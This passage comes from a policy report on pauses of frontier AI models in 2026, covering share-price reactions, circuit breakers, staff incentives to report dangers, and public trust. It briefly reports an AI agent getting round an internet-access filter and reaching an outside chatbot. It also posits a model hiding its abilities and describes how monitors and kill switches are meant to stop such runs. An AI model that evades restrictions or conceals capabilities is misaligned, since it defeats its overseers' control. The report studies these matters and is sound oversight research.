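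FutureSearch thought disclosure was the main risk to the timetable. A company that wants to list must describe important risks in its prospectus, and the securities regulator can ask for changes. One extra round of questions about the order could have pushed the listing into 2027. FutureSearch therefore lowered its estimate of the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from 88 to 78 per cent. A scheduled review would also belong in the prospectus, but the company could describe the review's usual length and cost.

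Anthropic disclosed the June order in its prospectus, published on 26 October, and warned that the government could take similar action again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Government contracts provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue, so the larger risk was that commercial customers would become wary of the company. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported a warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand more protection in their contracts. A customer might, for instance, ask for a refund clause in case officials switched a model off, which would shift more of the cost of an unexpected intervention to the developer.

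Investors also had to consider voluntary pauses by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. Other shareholders would therefore have little power to stop a voluntary pause that they thought too expensive.

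The June order did not prevent Anthropic's listing. The company sold shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale came about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast. The price might have been higher without the order, but Anthropic's revenue had grown too quickly since June for a simple before-and-after comparison to test this. Its third-quarter revenue was 47 per cent above the previous quarter's.

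### Calls to slow AI in September

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called for developers to slow their work on more capable models, and Sam Altman agreed. Chipmakers' shares fell when American markets opened on Monday. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by late morning an index of semiconductor companies was down almost 6 per cent, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were up by between 1.4 and 2 per cent. Amazon fell about 1.6 per cent.

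Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, attributed the difference to who pays for data centres. Nvidia earns money when cloud companies buy chips. If AI improved more slowly, Alphabet and Microsoft could stop building new data centres and earn money from the ones they already had. This fits the second channel, because investors seemed to expect slower AI progress without concluding that the whole industry had become worthless.

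The gap between the two groups is more informative than the chipmakers' fall alone, because other bad news should have affected both. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt had reached 5 per cent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Those events might still have hurt chipmakers more than the large cloud companies, because investors can react more strongly to interest rates when a company's value depends on rapid growth.

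News about OpenAI's listing is harder to dismiss. That same weekend, Altman said the company would not sell shares to the public in 2026 (Mint, *US market crash*). This mattered directly to companies that had invested in OpenAI. SoftBank, one of its main investors, fell 11 per cent on Monday, while Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent (樊, 2026, *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*). *Tech-Aktien stürzen ab* (Stephan, 2026) explained that a delayed listing could also postpone gains on Nvidia's own investments, since Nvidia had agreed in February to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI and had earlier committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic.

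It is also unclear whether investors thought the government had become more likely to act. Some people called for the government to impose a slowdown that weekend, but President Trump attacked Amodei's comments on Monday and promised to protect the industry. Nobody had stopped a model, and Luria doubted that developers were slowing down, because they had not announced a halt to training.

### OpenAI's training pause

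A closer test came later that month, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round a filter on its internet access. *Aktien von SK hynix und Samsung unter Druck* reported that shares in the Korean memory-chip makers SK hynix and Samsung fell 4.56 and 4.82 per cent on Monday 28 September. Shares in several American chip companies fell that afternoon.

*Rote Zahlen im Tech-Sektor* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that Meta fell by about 2 per cent before the American market opened. Two weeks earlier, it had risen when investors worried about a slowdown in AI. If Luria's explanation applied equally to both days, Meta should have risen again. Investors may have seen an actual security failure as worse news for AI companies than a call for caution, or they may have been reacting to something else.

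Investors also had other news to react to. StockStory's *Marvell Technology, Semtech, Lattice Semiconductor, and Micron Stocks Trade Down* (2026) reported that oil was above $106 a barrel, bond yields were rising and Micron was about to publish its results. According to finanzen.at's *Tech-Aktien unter Druck* (2026), investors were also responding to news from the Middle East and to a report that China might let its companies buy a new Nvidia chip. That report was bad for Chinese chipmakers but potentially good for Nvidia.

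Chip shares often move this much on ordinary business news. On 8 October Nvidia fell 2.94 per cent and AMD 3.9 per cent after reports that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had expected, according to *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫* (郑, 2026). Nvidia's fall was almost as large as the one on 14 September. The September losses may also have been temporary, since investors returned to AI shares about a week after Amodei's essay, partly because Meta's new assistant was popular.

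### The November election

Investors can respond to an intervention before it happens. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won control of Congress but before the new Congress had met, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 per cent and the semiconductor index over 12 per cent. Investors feared tougher rules on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months on fears of AI regulations* (2026).

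Much of that fear concerned rules on data centre construction, which several Democratic candidates had opposed. *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026) reported a UBS estimate that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the US capacity due to open in 2028. A law that paused one dangerous model would probably have a much smaller effect on demand for chips.

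The timing also complicates any simple explanation. The broader S&P 500 index had its best day in three months on 4 November, when investors already knew much of the election result. On 5 November, the chipmaker Qualcomm disappointed investors, and two Federal Reserve officials hinted at higher interest rates. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* (2026) also attributed the fall to investors taking profits after the previous day's rise and doubting the high prices of AI shares.

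The fall nevertheless affected Anthropic. Before 5 November, prospective buyers of its shares valued the company at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Afterwards they discussed $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If Anthropic had needed to sell shares that week, uncertainty about future rules could have made its funding more expensive.

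### What a proper event study would need

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a share's price. They first measure how the share normally moves with the rest of the market, then compare its actual return with the return they would have expected that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

*α* is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and *β* measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a chipmaker has an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.5. If the market falls 1 per cent and the chipmaker falls 4 per cent, its abnormal return is −2.5 per cent. Adding oil prices and interest rates to the formula would help with the September evidence.

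Measuring the market's response also requires knowing when investors learned the news. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic after American stock markets had closed for the weekend. The incident behind OpenAI's September pause happened eight days before chip shares fell. If information leaked before the news reports, measuring only the day they appeared would miss part of the effect. A shorter window, such as the hour around an announcement, would exclude more unrelated news, but it works only if the announcement was a surprise and its timing is known.

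One event is rarely enough to show how markets respond to an intervention. If a share's abnormal return normally has a daily standard deviation of 3 per cent, a single fall of 3.7 per cent is only slightly larger than a typical bad day. To detect an average effect of 2 per cent with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about nine independent events, and there have not yet been that many.

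Measuring expectations is the hardest problem, because share prices respond only to the part of an intervention that investors had not foreseen. Suppose a pause reduces a developer's value by 10 per cent and investors had already thought it 20 per cent likely. The price falls by only about 8 per cent on the day, because it already included part of the loss. If the same pause were certain and scheduled, the price would not fall on the day it began.

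An ordinary event study would therefore show no cost from a scheduled review, even if the review cost the developer $300 million, because investors would have priced in the cost earlier, when they learned that the law would pass. To compare routine reviews with emergency orders fairly, researchers would have to include the days when Congress voted on the law and when courts upheld it. They could estimate investors' expectations from option prices or betting markets, though these markets would need more trading than the Hyperliquid contract had.

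Future studies will be easier because Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. Researchers could compare them with shares in chipmakers and foreign developers to separate the three channels. If Anthropic's shares fell during a pause and recovered fully when it ended, lost sales were probably the main cause of the fall. If other American developers' shares also fell and stayed down, investors had probably changed their view of the government. The most useful comparison would be with OpenAI, but its shares do not yet trade publicly.

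### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges have been interrupting markets under published rules for much longer. Their circuit breakers, which American exchanges introduced after the crash of October 1987, give investors time to check the news and find buyers. Under the current rules, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 during the day stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the rest of the day. The first two limits do not apply near the end of the trading day.

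Critics worry that a known limit pulls the price towards it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6 per cent and an investor needs to sell by this afternoon. If trading might stop at 7 per cent, the investor has a reason to sell now. Other investors make the same calculation and their sales deepen the fall to 7 per cent, so the halt helps to cause the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent.

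China tried a circuit breaker for four trading days in January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent ended the day's trading. On 4 January, the first day, the index reached both limits. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within a few minutes, so the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

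The speed of the second fall is consistent with a magnet effect, since only two percentage points separated the limits. Investors who had not sold before the first halt knew they might have only minutes to do so before the market closed for the day. But investors also had other reasons to sell. China's currency was weakening and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, so the index might have fallen 7 per cent without the rule.

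The outcome was different in American markets at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trading stopped at the 7 per cent limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, but the index did not reach the 13 per cent limit on any of those days, although it closed 12 per cent lower on 16 March. The larger gap between the limits may have helped, because investors could continue to trade after the first halt without expecting an immediate closure. The Federal Reserve was also taking large measures to support markets that month, so the rule alone does not explain the outcome.

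### The model of Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a trading halt can draw prices toward the level that triggers it, even when investors behave sensibly. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, which is safe because they can sell some if the news gets worse.

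A halt removes that option. If an optimist has borrowed money and the news turns bad while trading is closed, the shares may become worth less than the debt. So nobody is willing to hold shares with borrowed money through the halt. The optimists must sell some of their shares before it begins, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimists to buy them.

Suppose, for example, that optimists think a share is worth 110 and pessimists think it is worth 90. By borrowing to buy shares, the optimists might keep the price at 105. When trading stops, the pessimists must be willing to hold some of the shares, so the price falls towards 90. Investors who expect a halt will therefore pay less than 105 beforehand. This moves the price closer to the limit that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely.

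In the model, a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and makes them more likely to reach the limit that triggers a halt. Volatility increases more when pessimists own only a small share of the wealth. The price then normally reflects mostly what optimists think, so it has further to fall when pessimists suddenly influence it. The model leaves out panics and trading mistakes, which halts are meant to contain, so it can explain a drawback of circuit breakers but cannot show whether that drawback outweighs their benefits.

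### Rushing before an AI threshold

The closest equivalent in AI may be a rushed release before a new rule takes effect. Suppose a 30-day review becomes compulsory on 1 March, and a developer expects to finish its own safety tests on 10 March. If it waits, it can release the model on 9 April. If it skips the remaining tests and releases the model on 28 February, it gains 40 days of sales, worth $400 million at $10 million a day. The rule might then lead developers to release less safe models in the weeks before it applies.

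A government could remove most of this gain by also reviewing models released shortly before the law took effect. But officials might then have to stop a model that customers already used, the disruption that review before release is meant to avoid. The government could also announce the law and apply it on the same day. Developers would then have little time to rush out models, but the agency would also have little time to hire evaluators. Reviewing recent models while they stay on sale, and stopping only those that fail, seems a reasonable compromise.

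A published deadline gives developers a reason to release before it, whereas unpredictable orders could delay releases. Linthicum thought the June order might make OpenAI hesitate. Hesitation could be good for safety if a developer used the time to improve its safeguards. Without a published standard, though, it might spend the time guessing what officials wanted.

Customers might also try to leave before a pause. If an agency published a model's test scores and the latest version was close to the limit, a hospital using it might move its work to another model. If many customers did this at once, the developer would lose income before officials had acted. As in Chen and colleagues' model, people would be acting early because they expected to lose the ability to adjust later.

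The comparison is weaker for a shutdown triggered by test results. Investors who sell shares push the price towards the circuit breaker, but customers who leave an AI model do not make it more capable of writing attack code, so the same spiral should not occur. It could occur if reports of misuse triggered the shutdown, because attackers who expected one might use the model as heavily as possible while they still had access. Their attacks would add to the reports and bring the shutdown forward.

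Users could do more lasting harm with downloadable models. If officials gave a week's notice that a developer must stop distributing a model's weights, people could download copies in that time and keep them. Officials could publish the general conditions for such an order in advance but give no notice of the particular order.

China's trial also suggests that the warning threshold should be well below the pause threshold. Suppose an agency warns a developer when its model scores 70 on a hacking test and pauses the model at 72. A small change to the model or the test could turn a warning into a pause before the developer could respond. A larger gap would give the developer time to add safeguards and customers time to prepare a replacement.

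## How interventions affect the developers' staff

Investors and customers have to guess why a model has gone offline, but the developer's staff often know more because they ran the tests, read the logs or built the safeguards. Sometimes they alone know of a problem that would justify a pause. Whether the power is routine or emergency therefore affects what they report and what they conclude when someone uses it.

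An employee who had seen Amazon's report and thought the flaws trivial had more reason than an outsider to suspect that hostility motivated the June order. Anthropic's staff saw the order as targeted pressure, according to a New York Times report summarised in AInauten's *Anthropic employees accuse Trump administration of targeting them*. Staff who believe this will probably be slower to tell officials bad news about the next model.

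### What it costs to report a danger

Suppose an engineer finds signs that a model is hiding some of its abilities. She thinks there is a chance *p* that the danger is real. If it is, she would give up an amount *B* of her own money to prevent the harm. A stop would cost her *C*, in lost share value and in damage to her colleagues' work. She also loses *k* if people know that she made the report, whether or not anyone acts on it. If *s* is the chance that a report leads to a stop, she gains by reporting when *s*(*pB* − *C*) is greater than *k*, or

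*p* > (*C* + *k*/*s*) ÷ *B*.

*C* can be large because staff own shares. In May 2025 Anthropic let employees of at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The share price valued the company at $61.5 billion. A year later investors valued it at about $965 billion, so shares worth $2 million in that sale would have been worth about $31 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

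The engineer in this example is less rich, with $5 million in shares. An emergency shutdown would cut their value by 4 per cent, or $200,000, and she would pay another $100,000 to spare her colleagues the disruption, so *C* is $300,000. For a routine stop lasting an afternoon, *C* is $10,000. The table shows how likely she must think the danger is before she reports it, if *B* is $1 million and *k* is $50,000.

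| Kind of stop | Chance that a report leads to a stop | If people know who reported | If the reporter loses nothing by reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency shutdown | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Short routine stop | 50% | 11% | 1% |
| Short routine stop | 10% | 51% | 1% |

Short stops make an engineer much more willing to report a danger, but only if someone acts on reports. If managers ignore nine reports in ten and she has no protection, she needs to be surer that the model is dangerous before reporting it than she would before triggering an emergency shutdown. Silence from the staff is also limited evidence that a model is safe. If engineers report only when they think the likelihood of danger is at least 40 per cent, officials would hear nothing about a model they thought 30 per cent likely to be dangerous.

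The example leaves out the value her shares would lose if the danger is real and becomes public later. That prospect would make her more willing to report it. The example also leaves out her colleagues. If ten people have seen the same evidence, each may wait for someone else to report it.

A financial stake does not always keep people quiet. Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak despite its investment in Anthropic. But Amazon had much less to fear from retaliation than an engineer does. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, The Hill reported. Six of them signed the complaint anonymously.

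### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but their airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a programme to collect reports of such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

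NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names and other identifying details from reports. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have sent in more than two million reports. This shows that people will report when it is fairly safe to do so, but not how much the immunity contributed, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Denmark allows a better comparison because it changed its rules in 2001, protecting air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported and keeping their reports confidential. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, counted 980 reports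 in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Publicity and a broader idea of what to report may explain part of the increase.

In the example's terms, these systems reduce *k*. They provide little evidence about *C*, because a pilot's report does not usually ground an aircraft. Pilots also tend to report their own mistakes and want protection from punishment by the state, whereas an AI engineer would be reporting on her employer's product and might fear her manager more than the state.

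Anonymity is also harder to preserve in an AI company than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if only five people ran a test, a report about it must have come from one of those five, even with the name removed. The obvious body to receive such reports is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Engineers might distrust it for the same reason that pilots distrusted the FAA.

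### The cord on Toyota's production line

Toyota deals with *C* by making stops short and ordinary. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord above the line, which lights a sign and calls a team leader. That part of the line stops only if they don't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station, which usually takes about a minute.

*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), a study of car factories, describes what happened when Toyota first let workers stop the production line. The line stopped all the time, and the workers became discouraged. But teams traced each fault to its cause, and by the time of the study the line hardly ever stopped, even though almost every worker in Toyota's plants could stop it. A trial of routine stops at an AI developer might therefore look like a failure in its first months.

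The same study counted 45 assembly defects per 100 cars at a California plant that Toyota ran with General Motors, and 135 at an ordinary General Motors plant in Massachusetts. The cord explains only part of the difference, because Toyota also brought different training, teamwork and job security.

A factory team leader can spot a loose bolt within a minute, but engineers might need weeks to understand a model they suspect of concealing its abilities. If they stopped work for an afternoon, they would often learn nothing new in that time, and someone would then have to decide whether to extend the stop.

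A stop also affects some staff more than others. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the company's total computing stayed almost the same while the Astra researchers bore the loss. An engineer who reports a problem with her own project would impose that loss on the people she sits next to.

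Toyota's stops happen inside the factory, and investors do not hear about each one. A developer can stop a training job just as quietly, causing almost no alarm, so routine stops are much easier to introduce in training than in a product with millions of users.

### When stopping becomes paperwork

Critics of routine stops make a good argument that people learn to avoid them. A company might use a safety form to ask staff whether a model has tried to get round a restriction, and stop work for two days if they answer "yes". After a few such delays, a team might start to record similar attempts as network errors. They could do this without lying, because many of these events are ambiguous. The forms would still arrive on time, but they would contain less and less of the evidence the company wanted.

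Frequent false alarms can have the same effect. If a monitor raises 200 alerts a week and two are real, a reviewer who dismisses all of them unread is right 99 per cent of the time.

OpenAI tried to counter hesitation by making a pause the default. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The engineer on duty therefore does not have to prove that the danger is real. OpenAI admitted that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

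A month later the approach failed in practice. When an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, the monitor detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but nobody shut the run down for about two and a half hours, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". It is unclear whether anyone hesitated because of the cost. The reviewer may have assumed that the run did not need to be stopped because the software had not stopped it.

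In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which lets a person or a monitoring system cut off a research job within 35 seconds, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). This suggests that stopping jobs is becoming an ordinary part of the work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that research jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe. A researcher who starts several jobs a day may be tempted to copy the previous day's argument.

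Developers could measure whether this happens by staging false emergencies without telling the reviewers, then recording how many the reviewers catch and how long they take to stop the job. Publishing the number of stops and false alarms would also help. OpenAI has released neither figure, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

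On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

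The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Individual comments ranged more widely. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes both and argues that the narrow request allowed people with such different views to sign. The letter is therefore good evidence that these employees want ways to slow AI to be prepared in advance,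 but it doesn't show whether they want governments to use those powers often.

The letter is weaker evidence of what most staff think. By the evening of 28 July, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed it, along with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff, according to a count that thezvi reproduces. The count relied on LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or may never have seen it.

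Signing was also fairly safe. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive signed, that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They may have been worried about online abuse or future employers, but if almost a quarter of signatories withhold their names from a letter that their bosses support, staff would need much stronger protection to make a report that could shut down a product.

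Anthropic's employees may also gain some influence over a pause through their votes. Under the company's prospectus, they receive a special class of shares that carries votes on a few matters but has no financial value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If the board wanted a long pause, some of the people able to resist it would own ordinary shares that were losing value.

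### Public resignations

Some researchers have resigned publicly instead. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former employees had earned. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned the same year and complained that the company had put new products ahead of safety. He later joined Anthropic and signed the 2026 letter.

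Resigning in protest is more convincing than signing an open letter because the employee gives up a job. But a resignation usually gives officials little to act on, because someone who leaves loses access to the evidence and may still be bound by confidentiality. The public learns that an insider is worried, but not which model to test. The employees who remain may also be less worried on average, which could make further reports less likely. A developer that briefly stops work when staff raise a concern gives them an alternative to leaving.

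### Foreign employees

The June order shut Anthropic's own foreign employees out of its newest models, and officials had earlier considered a broader restriction. According to a source cited by Gold (2026) in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, people discussing the 2 June executive order had suggested banning foreign nationals from working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, citing The Information, says that industry objections kept it out.

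Such a ban could affect a large part of the field. Just Security cites an estimate that in 2023 about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. The share of foreign nationals must be lower, because the estimate includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

Restrictions by nationality can also remove the people who would find dangers in a model. Testing a model for help with weapons or hacking may reveal export-controlled information to whoever runs the test. Just Security recommends light checks for most employees, closer checks for those who run such tests, and the strictest for the few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards. Some Chinese nationals would still have to stay out of certain weapons tests, because American arms-export rules generally deny them licences. If the government published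 these rules in advance, a developer could find replacements before a test began, whereas an order that took effect overnight might leave it without the person who understood the results.

Foreign staff also have more to lose by reporting. Someone on a work visa who loses a job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, and the Trump administration has proposed ending that grace period (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). If the visa risk raised *k* from $50,000 to $200,000 in the earlier example, the engineer's threshold for triggering a short routine stop would rise from 11 to 41 per cent, assuming that half of reports led to a stop.

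Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that the filing does not show any such action has begun. But an employee who believes the warning has a reason to avoid a dispute with officials, even if the developer would welcome her report.

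### Morale, recruitment and departures

There is no good public evidence on whether the 2026 pauses changed morale, recruitment or departures at frontier developers. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that immigration policy could make it harder to hire and keep skilled people, but it does not show that anyone has left. The resignations and the letter are also inconclusive, because people who were worried about AI may have acted for reasons unrelated to a pause.

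Staff totals would not help much, because growth as fast as Anthropic's could easily hide a rise in departures. Anthropic had a little over 800 employees in May 2025, according to The Decoder, and about 5,570 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026. OpenAI's September pause was also short, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

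A better test would compare foreign and American employees at Anthropic before and after June, and make the same comparison at OpenAI, whose foreign staff faced no such order. Suppose the yearly departure rate of foreign staff rose by six percentage points at Anthropic and two at OpenAI, while the rate for Americans stayed the same at both. The order might then account for about four points of the rise at Anthropic. The companies have the necessary records but have not published them.

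## How interventions affect the public

Most people learn from a headline or an error message that a model has gone offline. A sudden order could frighten them, because officials seem to have found something serious, or reassure them that somebody is watching the developers. Routine pauses might lead people to trust an agency whose reviews usually end well, or to stop paying attention and miss an important warning. The best evidence on these effects comes from cases involving vaccines, storms and terrorism.

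### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, American health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six women, out of almost 7 million people who had received it, developed rare blood clots in the brain. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later. The pause resembled the use of a pre-authorised emergency power, because an existing monitoring system had detected the cases and officials explained their reason on the first day.

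*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) combined two online surveys with 89,083 American respondents. Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines or opposed to them rose by 0.7 percentage points per day before the pause and 0.4 points per day during it, then stopped rising. The pause therefore does not seem to have sped up the rise.

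Much of that trend may have come from keen people getting vaccinated, which left a more hesitant group unvaccinated, rather than from people changing their minds. Hesitant people made up about 43 per cent of everyone surveyed before and during the pause and about 40 per cent afterwards.

The same team got more worrying results when it described the clots to unvaccinated people. About 48 per cent said the information made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43 per cent said it made them less willing to take the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which work differently and were not part of the pause. Reactions depended heavily on whether people trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the two agencies behind the pause.

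| Effect of hearing about the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More willing to take another COVID-19 vaccine | 44% | 13% |
| Less willing to take another COVID-19 vaccine | 22% | 64% |
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 47% | 19% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13% | 52% |

Both predictions about sudden orders were therefore right for some people. Among people who trusted the CDC, the pause raised confidence in safety monitoring much more often than it lowered it, and the reverse was true among those who did not. The two effects were about the same size, so on these figures a pause raises confidence overall only if at least half the public already trusts the agency.

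### Why the vaccine studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers asked about different things. In a poll that April, the health research group KFF found that 46 per cent of American adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, against 69 per cent for each of the other two. Confidence in one brand can fall while people go on getting vaccinated, because they can choose another brand.

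The effect of the pause is also hard to separate from the effect of the clots. The people who told Salmon's team they had become less willing had just read about a dangerous side effect, and they might have reacted the same way if the vaccine had stayed in use.

Europe is a better comparison, because governments there responded differently to the same news about AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared changes in vaccination rates in 19 countries that paused the vaccine, mostly for about a week, with those in 9 countries that did not. The pause was associated with a reduction of 0.52 percentage points in the share of adults who had received a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, but this was not statistically significant.

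That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the reported significance level implies that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 5. In a population of 100 million adults, a 6-point fall would mean 6 million people. People in the nine other countries had also heard that their neighbours had stopped using the vaccine. A YouGov poll taken that month, which Jain and Lorgelly cite, found that more people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe than safe.

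The vaccine evidence suggests that a short, well-explained pause probably doesn't greatly reduce overall use, although it can hurt the paused product and make some people suspicious of similar ones. An AI agency should be careful with this result, because vaccine regulators had decades of practice and people worried about one vaccine could take another that met the same need.

### Tornado warnings and false alarms

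The American weather service routinely issues tornado warnings, and on average 75 per cent of them are false alarms. That is close to the rate for the published test in the earlier example of 1,000 models, where 83 per cent of the stops affected safe models. If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, the effect should appear in how people respond to tornado warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, looked for this effect in American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They compared areas with different false-alarm rates and adjusted for other influences on casualties, such as storm strength. In areas where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injure between 14 and 32 per cent more.

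Later surveys found weaker effects or none. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys in the southeastern United States, with 4,162 respondents in total. It found that neither a county's real false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether its residents took shelter. Respondents generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the real one. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the mistakes.

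Other surveys have linked actual false-alarm rates to what people do, so the question is still open. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, whereas the surveys relied on self-reported behaviour. Someone who sincerely says she takes shelter may stay in bed when a warning comes at three in the morning. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado passes five miles away, one family may think the warning was wrong and another may feel lucky.

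Forecasters can reduce false alarms only by accepting other mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. An AI agency that raised its threshold to keep the public's attention would face the same tradeoff.

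Public indifference would matter less for a pause than for a tornado warning, because a paused model stops working whether or not anyone pays attention. It would matter if people had to do something afterwards, such as check code the model had written. False alarms also do more harm with AI, because a firm whose software stops may lose customers, while a family that takes shelter loses half an hour.

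### The colour-coded terrorism alert

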